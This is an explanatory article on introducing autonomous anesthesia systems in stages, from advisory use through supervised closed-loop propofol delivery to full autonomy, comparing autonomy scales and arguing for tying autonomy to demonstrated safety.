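# Staged clinical deployment of autonomous anesthesia systems: advisory use, closed-loop delivery and full autonomy

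## What an anesthetic involves and which parts a machine can control

Autonomous anesthesia systems are computer-controlled devices that choose the dose of an anesthetic drug and, in most designs, deliver it. *Autonomous Systems in Anesthesia*, a review by Zaouter, Joosten and colleagues (2020), dates the first attempts to the mid-1950s or earlier. Staged deployment introduces these systems into hospitals in steps. A system first advises an anesthesiologist, later delivers the drug while the anesthesiologist watches, and might eventually work with no clinician ready to take over. It advances only after it has proved safe at its current stage. The anesthesiologist is the physician who keeps a patient unconscious and alive during surgery, and choosing doses is only part of that job.

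### General anesthesia and sedation

General anesthesia is a drug-induced loss of consciousness so deep that even pain does not wake the patient. An unconscious patient can still move when the surgeon cuts, and heart rate and blood pressure can surge, so the anesthesiologist adds pain control and often muscle relaxation. The drugs also weaken breathing and can lower blood pressure, so someone has to support both until the drugs wear off.

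| Aim | Usual means | What a monitor can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Unconsciousness | Propofol into a vein, or an inhaled drug such as sevoflurane | Electrical activity of the brain |
| Pain control | An opioid such as fentanyl or remifentanil | Indirect signs such as heart rate |
| Muscle relaxation | A neuromuscular blocker such as cisatracurium | The twitch of a muscle when a stimulator excites its nerve |
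| Stable circulation | Fluids, and drugs such as phenylephrine that tighten blood vessels | Blood pressure, heart rate |
| Breathing | A tube in the airway and a ventilator | Oxygen in the blood, carbon dioxide in the breath |

The parts of an anesthetic listed in the table affect one another. Half of patients lose consciousness at a propofol concentration of 4 micrograms per milliliter, according to the review *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs* (Billard, 2015). Keeping half of them from reacting to a skin incision takes about 10, and to a breathing tube about 17. Opioids alone hardly put anyone to sleep, but combined with propofol they suppress the reaction to pain far more than the two effects added up, so an anesthesiologist who gives both can use much less propofol. A machine that adjusts only propofol is therefore controlling a drug whose effect depends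 on how much opioid someone else has given.

Real mixtures are even more complicated. In the case report *Electrocardiographic Interference on Bispectral Index Monitor*, a 46-year-old woman having stomach surgery for weight loss received midazolam beforehand, then fentanyl, lidocaine, propofol, cisatracurium and dexmedetomidine to induce anesthesia, and then sevoflurane to maintain it.

Sedation is a lighter form of the same process. The American Society of Anesthesiologists grades it by how the patient responds, and Ipas' *Clinical Updates in Reproductive Health* reprints the 2024 wording of the society's statement. A minimally sedated patient answers normally. A moderately sedated patient still responds purposefully to a voice or a touch and breathes adequately without help. A deeply sedated patient responds purposefully only to repeated or painful stimulation, and flinching from pain does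 not count as a purposeful response. Breathing may also become inadequate at this level.

Patients drift between these levels, and nobody can always predict where a dose will leave a particular person. The Society therefore expects anyone who gives moderate sedation to be able to rescue a patient who has slipped into deep sedation, and anyone who gives deep sedation to be able to rescue one who has slipped into general anesthesia. Rescue in this clinical sense means correcting poor breathing, low oxygen or low blood pressure and bringing the patient back to the intended level. (In the context of automation the word covers any intervention by which the supervising clinician corrects or overrides the machine.)

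The rule for propofol is stricter because the depth of sedation can change quickly and no drug reverses propofol's effects. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2004) says patients given propofol should receive the care required for deep sedation, even when the aim is moderate sedation. By that reasoning, a propofol machine meant only for light sedation still needs someone nearby who can manage a patient under general anesthesia.

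### The work around the drugs

Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans, pays a physician for directing an anesthetic only under the conditions reproduced in FindLaw's *Conditions for payment*. The physician must examine the patient beforehand, prescribe the plan, take part in person in the most demanding parts (going under and waking up, where they apply), check on the anesthetic often, stay on hand for emergencies and see to the care afterwards. One physician may direct up to four anesthetics at once if qualified people do the rest of the work. The rule therefore already lets the physician leave during the less demanding parts, but the American monitoring standards, as summarized in OpenAnesthesia's *ASA standards for basic anesthetic monitoring*, require a qualified person in the room throughout.

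The examination beforehand also matters for dosing. *The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models* (Absalom and Schnider, 2025) discusses a British investigation of cardiac arrests around surgery. Reviewers judged the care before the arrest poor in more than half of the cases in which intravenous anesthesia seemed to have contributed. One recurring fault was failing to fit the dose, or the first target, to the patient and the situation. Age and frailty raised the risk.

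Once the drugs take effect, the anesthesiologist usually has to keep the patient's airway open, often by passing a tube into the windpipe, and needs another plan in case the tube won't go in. During the operation, the anesthesiologist also watches the surgeon and can deepen the anesthetic before a cut. A device that reads only the patient's brain signal can't anticipate the cut, so it can adjust the anesthetic only after the patient reacts.

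British anesthetists keep the Association of Anaesthetists' *Quick reference handbook* within reach for rare emergencies, since mental load in a crisis can impair performance. It contains 25 guidelines for particular problems, including massive blood loss, a patient who is on fire, and failure of the mains oxygen or electricity. Treating a severe allergic reaction, for example, involves little that resembles adjusting an infusion. Under the handbook's guideline, the team rapidly gives 20 milliliters of fluid per kilogram (1.4 liters for a 70-kilogram adult) and repeats this until the blood pressure recovers. The team must also take timed blood samples, arrange a critical care bed and make sure that nobody gives the suspected trigger again.

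Managing massive bleeding takes several people. *Current Status of Clinical Engineer Anesthesia Assistants*, a study at one Japanese institution, describes anesthesiologists watching the surgical site, transfusing and talking with the surgeons while technically trained assistants prepare blood and call for help. The assistants worked about 862 hours on anesthesia, including roughly 146 hours when they monitored patients by themselves while vital signs were stable. A dosing machine could most easily take on those 146 hours.

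A human anesthetist is still a fallible safeguard. In its 2015 monitoring standard, the British anesthetists' association (then called the AAGBI) named the presence of a trained anesthetist as the main determinant of patient safety, but added that human error is inevitable.

### The bispectral index

A machine needs a numerical measure of unconsciousness to regulate it. This is usually the bispectral index (BIS), which a monitor computes from electrodes on the forehead. BIS runs from 0 (a flat brain signal) to 100 (fully awake), and anesthesiologists generally aim for 40 to 60 during general anesthesia.

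*Advances in anesthesia technology are improving patient care, but many challenges remain* describes the components of the bispectral index. In light anesthesia, the index depends mostly on the power of fast brain waves (30 to 47 cycles per second) relative to slower ones (11 to 20). At surgical depth, it depends mostly on a second ratio, which reflects how waves of different frequencies are coupled. In very deep anesthesia, it depends on how much of the time the signal is flat. The developers derived the index from recordings of volunteers who received increasing doses of isoflurane or propofol. The manufacturer has kept the exact formula secret, as *Data Driven Investigation of Bispectral Index Algorithm* notes.

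All of these are features of an electrical signal that things besides anesthesia also alter. Forehead muscles produce fast electrical activity, which can push the number up in a patient who is deeply unconscious. Ketamine also raises it falsely, and dexmedetomidine produces slow waves that make it unreliable, according to *Neuromonitoring depth of anesthesia and its association with postoperative delirium*. *Data Driven Investigation* adds pacemakers, warm-air blowers, heart-lung machines, low body temperature and low blood sugar to the list. In the woman with seven drugs, the interference came from the heart's electrical signal.

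Errors in the other direction are more worrying. *Suxamethonium induces a prompt increase in the bispectral index* cites an experiment by Messner and colleagues in which a muscle relaxant lowered the BIS of three awake volunteers. The monitor ought to detect awareness in paralyzed patients because they cannot signal that they are awake. An older British audit by the Royal College of Anaesthetists collected 141 reports of certain, probable or possible accidental awareness, six of them in patients with a processed EEG monitor. These six reports don't give a failure rate, because the auditors could not confirm that the monitors had been on throughout, and anesthetists seemed to reserve them for particular cases.

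A clinician can discount a doubtful bispectral index (BIS) reading. Absalom and Schnider report that British and Japanese guidelines recommend checking the signal quality and the raw EEG, and weighing both against the other clinical signs.

### Why the effect lags behind the dose

Propofol acts in the brain, but the pump puts it into the blood. From there it also spreads into muscle and fat, while the body eliminates the rest. Pharmacologists describe this with a model of three linked compartments, to which they add a tiny fourth, the effect site, to represent the brain. A single constant, ke0, sets how quickly the effect site catches up with the blood. If a pump holds the blood at concentration Cp from the start, the effect-site concentration after t minutes is

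Ce = Cp × (1 − e^(−ke0 × t)).

The delay can be long. *High initial target blood concentration in target-controlled infusion* describes a common propofol pump set to 3.0 micrograms per milliliter. The calculated blood concentration reaches that target in about 15 seconds, but the calculated brain concentration takes about 15 minutes. The pump uses the Marsh model, and *Target-Controlled Infusion of Propofol* (Šafránková and Bruthans, 2025) gives the model's original ke0 as 0.26 per minute. With that value, the formula gives a brain concentration of 98 percent of the target at 15 minutes, which is consistent with the pump's calculation. The modified Marsh model, which is now more common, has a ke0 of 1.21 per minute, and with that value the calculated brain concentration reaches 98 percent in little over three minutes. Two pumps using different versions of the model can therefore show very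 different brain concentrations for the same patient at the same moment, because both calculate the concentration without measuring it.

Because of the lag, anyone who sees a high BIS and keeps adding propofol before the earlier dose has taken effect will overshoot. The drug's concentration in the blood also takes longer to halve after a long infusion than after a short one, because the tissues return stored drug to the blood.

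### One patient, three ways to run the infusion

An anesthesiologist dosing propofol by hand might give a 70-kilogram patient 70 milligrams, or 1 milligram per kilogram, and then add 10 milligrams at a time until the patient is deep enough. Clinicians did this in the trial *Comparison of the target-controlled infusion and the manual infusion of propofol anesthesia*, whose patients needed only a few minutes of anesthesia for electroconvulsive therapy. For a longer operation, the anesthesiologist would follow with an infusion and adjust its rate by judgment, using experience to allow for the drug's delayed effect.

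In target-controlled infusion, or TCI, the pump does that arithmetic. The anesthesiologist enters the patient's weight and a target blood concentration, say 3.0 micrograms per milliliter. With the Marsh values that Billard tabulates, this patient's blood compartment holds 16 liters, so the pump first delivers about 48 milligrams as fast as it can. Holding the target then takes 13 milligrams a minute, because the drug is moving into the tissues as well as leaving the body. As the tissues fill, the infusion rate falls toward 5.7 milligrams a minute, the rate at which the body eliminates the drug. The pump updates the infusion rate every 1 to 10 seconds. If the anesthesiologist lowers the target, the pump stops until the calculated concentration has fallen to the new target.

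Billard finds that the clearest benefit of TCI is a lighter workload for the same quality of control. According to Absalom and Schnider, 27 percent of patients in Britain received fully intravenous anesthesia in 2021, up from 8 percent in 2013, and TCI accounts for about 70 percent of that use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any TCI pump as of 2015.

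But the pump would treat every other 70-kilogram adult identically, and it would carry on unchanged if the needle had slipped out of the vein. In records of more than 4,500 patients whose anesthetists aimed for a BIS of 40 to 60, the middle 95 percent ended up with propofol targets from 1.5 to 3.5. Šafránková and Bruthans report that patient characteristics explained only 10.2 percent of that variation. More elaborate models have not solved the problem. When Coetzee and colleagues compared measured BIS with the predictions of the Eleveld model, which was built from 1,033 patients, the 95 percent limits of error ran from about 28 points too low to 26 too high, although the whole target range is only 20 points wide. Absalom and Schnider conclude that further models are unlikely to help patients much and that clinicians should focus on fitting the dose to the individual.

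Suppose that our patient needs only 2.0. At a target of 3.0 the BIS sits at 32, and stays there until somebody notices.

The third method uses that reading. The anesthesiologist sets a target BIS of 50, and every few seconds the device compares the measured value with the target and adjusts the infusion to reduce the difference. *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia* (Seger and Cannesson, 2020) likens this to cruise control, which reads a car's speed and adjusts the engine. An anesthesiologist who watches the BIS and turns a dial is closing the same loop by hand. *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems* (Khodaei, Candelino and colleagues, 2019) points out that with automatic control, the clinician's task shifts to setting the goals and judging how well the therapy works.

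With our patient's BIS at 32, the device now reduces the propofol toward the dose this person needs, which nobody had to know in advance. When the surgeon cuts and the BIS climbs to 65, the device gives more. It also gives more if the BIS climbs because the forehead muscles have tensed, and the unneeded propofol may lower the blood pressure. If the needle has slipped out, the BIS rises as the patient wakes, and the device speeds up the pump even though the drug is leaking into the bedsheets, whereas a person would check the arm. A designer can anticipate some of this, since a BIS that keeps rising while the infusion rises is a warning sign, and Khodaei and colleagues list the detection of blocked lines and detached sensors among the potential benefits of continuous measurement.

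### Which parts suit a feedback loop

A closed loop works where a monitor gives a trustworthy reading, a pump or ventilator can change that reading, and the device's effect on it stays the same. Muscle relaxation comes close to meeting these conditions, since the effect is measurable and Billard calls the modeling simple. In practice, however, the reading is often missing. A more recent audit by the Royal College of Anaesthetists found that anesthetists used the recommended quantitative method in only 24 percent of the cases in which they monitored relaxation at all.

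Blood pressure is easy to measure, and according to Zaouter and colleagues, the first closed-loop device that researchers described controlled it and reached the market. But a fall in pressure can result from too much propofol, an allergic reaction or a bleeding artery. A system that treated every fall with a drug to constrict the blood vessels could keep the pressure steady for a while as the patient bled. Controlling breathing poses the same problem. Seger and Cannesson imagine a ventilator that adjusts itself according to exhaled carbon dioxide. It would work well until a clot in the lung, a misplaced tube or a loose hose changed the reading, because adjusting ventilation can't fix any of those problems.

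Pain is the hardest part of an anesthetic to measure. Early developers concentrated on unconsciousness and muscle relaxation because no monitor could reliably assess pain in an unconscious patient. Newer indices combine heart rate, the shape of the pulse wave and the skin's electrical conductance, and one of them has tracked the pain of incision. Seger and Cannesson caution that patients with chronic pain may score differently from healthy ones, so a controller that used such an index to dose an opioid would have to account for the difference.

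## How advice, supervised delivery and autonomous delivery differ

Each mode responds differently to the 70-kilogram patient described earlier, whose BIS is 32 because the propofol target is higher than this person needs. In advisory use, a screen shows a lower suggested target, and the anesthesiologist checks the signal and decides whether to reset the pump. In supervised closed-loop delivery, the device lowers the propofol itself while the anesthesiologist watches and can take over at once. In autonomous delivery, the device also lowers the propofol itself, but if an electrode then comes off the forehead, the device has to keep the patient safe because nobody is standing by to do it.

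Four questions separate the stages.

| | Advisory use | Supervised closed-loop delivery | Autonomous delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target? | Clinician | Clinician | Usually a clinician, beforehand |
| Who changes the drug? | Clinician | System | System |
| Who monitors? | Clinician, with the system's help | System follows one or a few measurements; clinician watches the patient and the system | System, including its own faults and limits |
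| Who is the fallback? | Clinician | Clinician, immediately | System |

Advice and delivery differ in who changes the drug, while supervised and autonomous delivery differ in who acts as the fallback when something goes wrong. Who sets the target hardly affects the classification. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes closed-loop devices in general as pursuing a response that the user sets. This can remain true with nobody in the room, just as a passenger still chooses the destination of a fully automated car.

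Monitoring causes the most confusion, because a closed-loop device reads the BIS far more often than any person would. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to car automation terms, gives this rule: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." By that rule, an anesthesiologist who must watch the pump is still giving the anesthetic, no matter how rarely they touch it.

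The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017) divides a task a little differently, into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it. A machine can take over each function to a different degree. This division describes advice more precisely, since the machine generates options and a person selects one. But it doesn't include the fallback, which a hospital would need to know about before it let a clinician leave.

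### Automation, autonomy and accuracy

Seger and Cannesson call a machine automated when it can change what it does without direct input to meet an objective set by its user. There is much less agreement about autonomy. The IEC report cites a robotics definition, the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. That would cover any closed loop while no one intervened. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, uses a stricter definition, in which an automatic system makes small, predictable corrections and fails when conditions change too much, whereas an autonomous system can replan the task. Under that definition, an ordinary propofol controller would be automatic but not autonomous, even with no clinician present.

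The engineers' association SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) because some people use it only for full automation and others for any automation. The strict sense is the useful one for deciding whether a clinician may leave. Within stated limits, a system that is autonomous in this sense handles its own failures and needs nobody ready to step in.

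How well a system doses is a separate question from how autonomous it is. In the randomized trial *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, a system controlled a sedative, an opioid and a muscle relaxant together. It kept sedation, pain control and relaxation adequate for 87 percent of the time, against 65 percent for dosing by hand. Although the system did better than the clinicians on this measure, it could still need a clinician when a syringe ran out.

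In SAE International's taxonomy, a system's level of automation depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do, not on whether a person is present or attentive. If a car relies on a human fallback, a driver who falls asleep is still the designated fallback. A car designed to need no driver keeps its level even when a test driver sits in it. By the same logic, a pump designed for supervised use does not become autonomous when the anesthesiologist leaves the room. However, no set of tests can conclusively verify a level, so the level alone is weak evidence of safety.

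### Two six-level scales

The driving scale runs from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a typical driver could. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the driver may stop supervising but must take over when alerted. At Level 4 the car needs no human driver, but only under certain conditions.

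*Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed a version of these levels for medical robots, with surgery as the main example. Goldman, at Massachusetts General Hospital, and colleagues later adapted the levels to medical systems on a poster for the American Society of Anesthesiologists' annual meeting (Goldman, 2023, *Remote Control of Medical Devices*).

| Level | Goldman's medical scale | Nearest stage | Yang and colleagues' robot scale | Nearest stage |
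|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Caregiver does everything, such as setting alarm limits by hand | None | Robot follows the surgeon's commands | None |
| 1 | System sometimes assists: it detects an abnormal heart rhythm and offers treatment guidance | Advisory use | Robot gives mechanical guidance; surgeon keeps continuous control | Roughly advisory use |
| 2 | System does part of the care: it adjusts a sedative to hold a depth score while the caregiver keeps monitoring | Supervised closed-loop delivery | Robot sews where the surgeon has indicated; surgeon watches and intervenes | Supervised closed-loop delivery |
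| 3 | System also monitors in some situations; caregiver must take over on request | Between supervised and autonomous delivery | Robot works out strategies; surgeon selects or approves one, without close oversight afterwards | Advisory use for the plan, then loose supervision |
| 4 | Caregiver need not take over, under certain conditions | Autonomous delivery | Robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | Supervised closed-loop delivery |
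| 5 | System does all medical tasks under all conditions | Beyond autonomous delivery, which has limits | Robot performs an entire operation with no human | Autonomous delivery or beyond |

The scales classify advice differently. SAE International's driving scale excludes information and warnings because they do none of the driving, while Goldman puts treatment guidance at Level 1. Yang and colleagues define Level 1 as physical help, and Attanasio and colleagues add cognitive help when they restate that scale.

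The two medical scales use different criteria for Level 3. Goldman considers whether the caregiver must be ready to take over, and Yang and colleagues consider who approved the plan. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* gives a third version of the level, called "supervised autonomy". Under Goldman's definition, the caregiver can relax more than in supervised closed-loop delivery, but the patient still depends on the caregiver responding in time, so Level 3 belongs with supervised delivery for staffing purposes.

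The disagreement over Level 4 could hurt patients. In Goldman's version, the provider does not have to take back control. Yang and colleagues compare their Level 4 robot to a resident, a surgeon in training who operates under a senior surgeon's supervision. A hospital that bought a "Level 4" device could let the doctor leave if the manufacturer had used Goldman's scale, but would have to keep one there if it had used Yang's.

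Goldman's Level 4 examples also fit the definition poorly. One system gives a burn patient fluids and painkillers according to urine output, and the other adjusts inhaled oxygen to hold a target level in the blood. If either system can't reach its target or exceeds a preset limit, it alerts the caregiver, and control may revert to them. On the driving scale, a Level 4 car may also prompt its passenger to take over, but it must reach safety by itself if the passenger doesn't respond. A patient whose blood oxygen keeps falling at the highest oxygen setting is not safe if nobody comes. Unless the oxygen system has some further remedy, it looks more like Level 3.

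Researchers using the same autonomy scale can rate the same field differently. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that some devices and procedures had already reached Level 3. A few years later, Attanasio and colleagues used the same six levels and put commercial surgical robots at Level 0. The ratings may differ partly because Yang and colleagues included powered artificial legs.

### Hard cases

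Target-controlled infusion fits none of the three stages. The pump does more than advise, since it changes its own rate, but it takes no measurements from the patient. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) reserves the term "closed-loop" for devices that use feedback from a sensor of the patient's physiology. SAE International similarly leaves ordinary cruise control at Level 0 because it holds a speed without responding to traffic. Cruise control still uses more feedback than the infusion pump, because it measures the speed it is holding.

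*The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* separates control of a device's own variables from control of the patient's. An anesthesia machine that holds a gas concentration chosen by the clinician can do either, depending on which concentration it holds. A machine that keeps the inhaled oxygen at the clinician's setting controls only its own variable. Other machines measure the anesthetic at the end of each exhaled breath (the end-tidal concentration) and adjust the supply to hold that value. This makes the patient part of the loop, because the patient's uptake of the gas alters the reading. The FDA lists end-tidal control alongside an infusion driven by the brain's electrical activity, and Goldman puts both at Level 2.

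End-tidal control is therefore supervised closed-loop delivery, but it automates a smaller part of the anesthesiologist's judgment than a BIS controller does, because it regulates how much drug is in the patient rather than an estimate of the drug's effect. If the clinician sets the gas concentration too low for the patient, the patient can wake up even though the machine is holding that concentration exactly.

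The boundary of advisory use blurs when the clinician can accept advice with one touch. Suppose that software suggests cutting our patient's propofol target to 2.0, the anesthesiologist taps the screen, and the pump carries out that decision. A practical test is whether the dose changes if the clinician does nothing. A system that waits for approval is still an adviser, while one that goes ahead after ten seconds without a response is a closed loop that the clinician can veto.

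Tapping to accept a recommendation is a decision only if the clinician has the time and information to refuse. An anesthesiologist who taps "accept" 60 times an hour may be relaying the system's recommendations more than supervising it. Requiring a tap does not remove automation bias, the tendency to believe automated information without verifying it, which the FDA lists among the hazards of closed-loop devices.

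On the driving scale, Levels 3 to 5 require the system to do all of the moment-to-moment driving, so a car that automates only its speed stays at Level 1 however well it handles failures. Goldman's version instead puts a device that adjusts only oxygen at Level 4. This makes sense in anesthesia, where a machine may control one drug while clinicians do everything else.

Because opioids strengthen propofol's effect, an autonomous propofol controller would have to cope with however the clinician doses the opioid. It would also have to keep the patient safe without the clinician checking its screen, since a system that depends on those checks for safety is supervised.

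The last hard case is one clinician at a desk who covers several rooms. For automated driving, SAE International distinguishes two remote roles. A remote fallback-ready user must take over when the car signals for it. A remote assistant supplies information, such as that the object in the road is an empty bag, but the automated system must still keep the car safe. A clinician who has to run to the room is a fallback, so the system in that room is not autonomous. A system that can keep the patient safe until advice arrives may be autonomous.

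The distinction matters because the clinician serving as the fallback can be busy. Suppose four patients each need the clinician for two minutes in every hour, at unrelated times. When one of them needs help, the chance that the clinician is already busy with one of the other three is 1 − (29/30)³, or about 10 percent. The times might also be related, since a fault in shared software could make all four patients need help at once. Medicare's rule that lets a physician direct four anesthetics avoids this problem because other qualified people are looking after the patients.

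### The operating envelope

The operating envelope is the set of patients, procedures, drugs and conditions for which a system may act. SAE International calls the equivalent for cars the operational design domain, which can include road types, weather, speed and time of day. An automation level is hard to interpret without knowing this domain. Driverless airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers. A Level 3 car that handles open roads and bad weather is much harder to build, even though its level is lower.

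SAE International warns against reading the levels as a ranking of merit or sophistication, or as an order of deployment. Nothing in the scale implies that a system should pass through Level 2 before Level 4, so using that sequence in anesthesia needs a separate justification.

For a propofol controller, the envelope might be planned abdominal surgery in otherwise healthy adults who receive propofol and remifentanil, have no pacemaker and get no ketamine, since pacemakers and ketamine can both distort the BIS. A clinician can check for a pacemaker beforehand, and even at Level 4, Goldman has providers make sure the treatment is within the system's capabilities before they start it.

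But an operation can move outside the controller's operating envelope partway through, for example if the patient starts to bleed or someone injects ketamine. Under the driving taxonomy, Level 3 and Level 4 systems are expected to monitor and enforce their own limits. A controller that reads only the BIS can't do this, and after ketamine it would respond to the falsely high reading by giving more propofol. A supervising anesthesiologist knows about the ketamine and can switch the controller off. Without supervision, the machine would need a sensor or a reliable record for every condition that could take it outside its envelope.

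Because envelopes are specific, a system can be at one stage for one task and at a different stage for another. *Robotic Anesthesia* distinguishes pharmacological robots, which calculate doses, from manual robots, which help with tasks such as inserting a breathing tube or performing a nerve block, and success with one kind is not evidence about the other.

The stage can also change between phases of the same anesthetic. Companies in Japan began promoting automated anesthesia systems in 2023, but according to *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection*, anesthesiologists still have to switch modes by hand as the patient goes under and wakes up. The study uses video of staff covering the patient with sterile drapes to predict when surgery will start. Goldman classes a machine that changes phases automatically as Level 3, one level above a machine that only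 holds the gas concentration.

Safety also depends on where the system is used. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* predicts that automatic fluid control will be safe first in the operating room, where an anesthesiologist constantly supervises and can intervene. The same controller could have much weaker backup on an ordinary ward.

In an operating room, systems at different levels of autonomy can run at the same time on the same patient, whereas a driver uses a car's supervised highway steering and unsupervised parking one after another. A closed loop might give propofol while software advises on fluids and the anesthesiologist manages the airway by hand. If the propofol lowers the patient's blood pressure, the fluid software may recommend more fluid when the patient needs less propofol. Testing each system separately could miss this interaction.

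### Where the driving analogy fails

Level 4 driving depends on what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car might pull onto the shoulder, turn on its hazard lights and call for help. Switching off an anesthesia controller doesn't make the patient safe, because an unconscious patient still needs someone or something to support breathing and circulation.

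*A Review of Modern Control Strategies for Clinical Evaluation of Propofol Anesthesia* notes that both underdosing and overdosing an anesthetic drug can cause serious complications. If a failing controller stops the pump, the patient may wake during surgery, perhaps while paralyzed. If the patient has already had too much, the drug continues to suppress breathing after the pump stops. Holding the last infusion rate may work for a while, but it preserves any dosing error that a faulty sensor has just caused. A preset average rate would be wrong for many patients.

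An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the safest state a system can attain from the state people should expect it to attain. Suppose a car hits a deer, loses its sensors and stops in a traffic lane because it can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping there may be the best it can do, but the automated driving system has still failed, because the rest of the car works and there is a shoulder it should be expected to reach. If "minimal risk" meant the safest state a system could attain, every system would achieve it by definition, and the difference between Levels 3 and 4 of driving automation would disappear.

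Sounding an alarm and stopping may be the best response available to a propofol pump, but the patient still needs to keep breathing, maintain a blood pressure and stay unconscious until the surgeon can finish or safely pause. The last clinician could not leave during general anesthesia if the system controlled only propofol, because it would have no control over the ventilator or the circulation.

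The comparison with driving fits light sedation better, because stopping the drug usually lets the patient wake, which is close to a safe state. Stopping works only if the machine does it before the patient drifts into deeper sedation.

Taking over from an autonomous system also differs between driving and anesthesia. A Level 3 car keeps driving for at least several seconds after it alerts the driver to take over, and the driver can see what is happening through the windshield. An anesthesiologist coming from another room has to find out which drugs the patient has received, what the surgeon is doing and whether the monitor is reliable, and might have to start ventilating the patient before knowing any of this.

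## The argument for tying autonomy to demonstrated safety

Gating keeps an anesthesiologist beside the patient until good evidence shows that the patient no longer needs one. The argument for it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An error in dosing an anesthetic can harm a patient quickly, and some of the harm is permanent.
2. Good performance in simulations and on recorded cases does not establish that a system is safe in patients.
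3. A system with less autonomy exposes patients to less risk while evidence about it accumulates.
4. Results from one stage are evidence about how safe the system would be at the next.
5. Therefore a system should gain autonomy only as the evidence for its safety grows.

All four premises are empirical, so any of them could be false for a particular system. The conclusion also depends on a value judgment that the harm prevented by gating matters more than the harm patients suffer while they wait for a better system. Someone who rejects that judgment could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion.

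### How well the premises hold

Too much propofol can stop a patient's breathing, but some harm takes longer to appear. *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) discusses software that doses fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. A dose can change blood pressure at once, affect the kidneys hours or days later, and influence the patient's final outcome weeks later. A clinician watching the monitor can correct the blood pressure but won't see the kidney damage. Supervision protects mainly against fast harm, so a safety test for granting more autonomy would miss slower harm if it counted only events in the operating room.

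Festor and colleagues also explain why tests outside the clinic fall short. Their sepsis software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a strategy from the results of its own or other people's actions. Such a program can learn a video game by trial and error because its mistakes hurt nobody and it can observe everything that matters in the game. With patients, trial and error is dangerous, measurements reveal only part of their condition, and no simulator is realistic enough to replace them. Recorded cases don't solve the problem because they show what happened after the doses clinicians gave, not what would have happened after the doses the software would have chosen.

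Software can also work well for its developer and badly elsewhere. Alon Bergman, a fellow at Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes from the Epic Sepsis Model that good reports from a vendor don't guarantee good performance in a hospital's own patients. Much of medical AI has not yet been tested that way. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to sort 8,532 registered studies. In 38 percent, researchers were testing software on past data, and in another 21 percent the software ran alongside care without influencing it.

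Less autonomy means less risk only if clinicians catch the software's errors. Suppose the software suggests a dangerous dose in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and the anesthesiologist catches nine out of ten of these. In advisory use, a dangerous dose would reach 1 patient in 10,000. If the software delivered doses with nobody watching, a dangerous dose would reach 1 patient in 1,000.

The JAMA opinion piece *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* challenges this reasoning. It argues that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, a human who steps in to correct it is likely to make the results worse. In anesthesia, this would happen if an anesthesiologist overrode more good doses than bad ones. But the piece is about cognitive work such as diagnosis and choosing tests. Its claim also holds only where AI is already consistently better, while gating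 is for the period before anyone knows whether it is.

The argument's weakest premise is that evidence from one stage carries over to the next. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey of language models in medicine, recommends that software that takes actions should first complete whole tasks successfully under human oversight. But those successes depend on both the clinician and the software, so they may reveal little about how the software would perform alone.

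The machine may also change between stages. Rokach points out that developers retrain and update clinical AI, so a system may change while a trial is evaluating it. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a related danger that Michelle Mello of Stanford calls "scope creep": once a hospital has accepted a tool, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received.

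### What drug trials, surgery and medical training can lend

Medicine already introduces new drugs in steps. Researchers usually test a drug first in a small group of volunteers to find doses that people tolerate (phase 1). They then give it to patients to look for signs of benefit and common side effects (phase 2), and compare it with existing treatment or a placebo in larger trials (phase 3). Monitoring for rare harms follows approval. Anesthesia can introduce autonomous systems in a similar way, exposing a few patients before many, with a chance to stop at each step.

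Successive phases of drug trials test the same drug in more, and more varied, patients. When an anesthesia system moves from supervised to autonomous delivery, the treatment itself changes, because it loses the clinician who was catching the system's errors. The comparison with drug trials therefore supports expanding a system's use gradually within a stage, but offers much less support for moving from one stage to the next.

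The IDEAL framework for new operations (idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study) allows for changes to the treatment during evaluation. A surgeon tries an operation in one or a few patients and refines it in a small group. More surgeons then learn it and agree on how to perform it, a trial compares it with the alternatives, and registries follow patients for years. Developers of a propofol controller could similarly adjust it in early patients and then freeze the design before the main trial. IDEAL also takes account of the operator's learning curve, which matters for anesthesiologists who are new to supervising a machine. However, a surgeon is present at every stage of IDEAL, so the framework has no equivalent of full autonomy.

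Medical training comes closest to gating because it gradually increases independence itself. A trainee anesthesiologist works first with a supervisor in the room, then with one nearby, and eventually alone. Independence can also remain partial throughout a career. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes how American nurse practitioners may work independently, in collaboration with a physician, or under a physician's continuing supervision.

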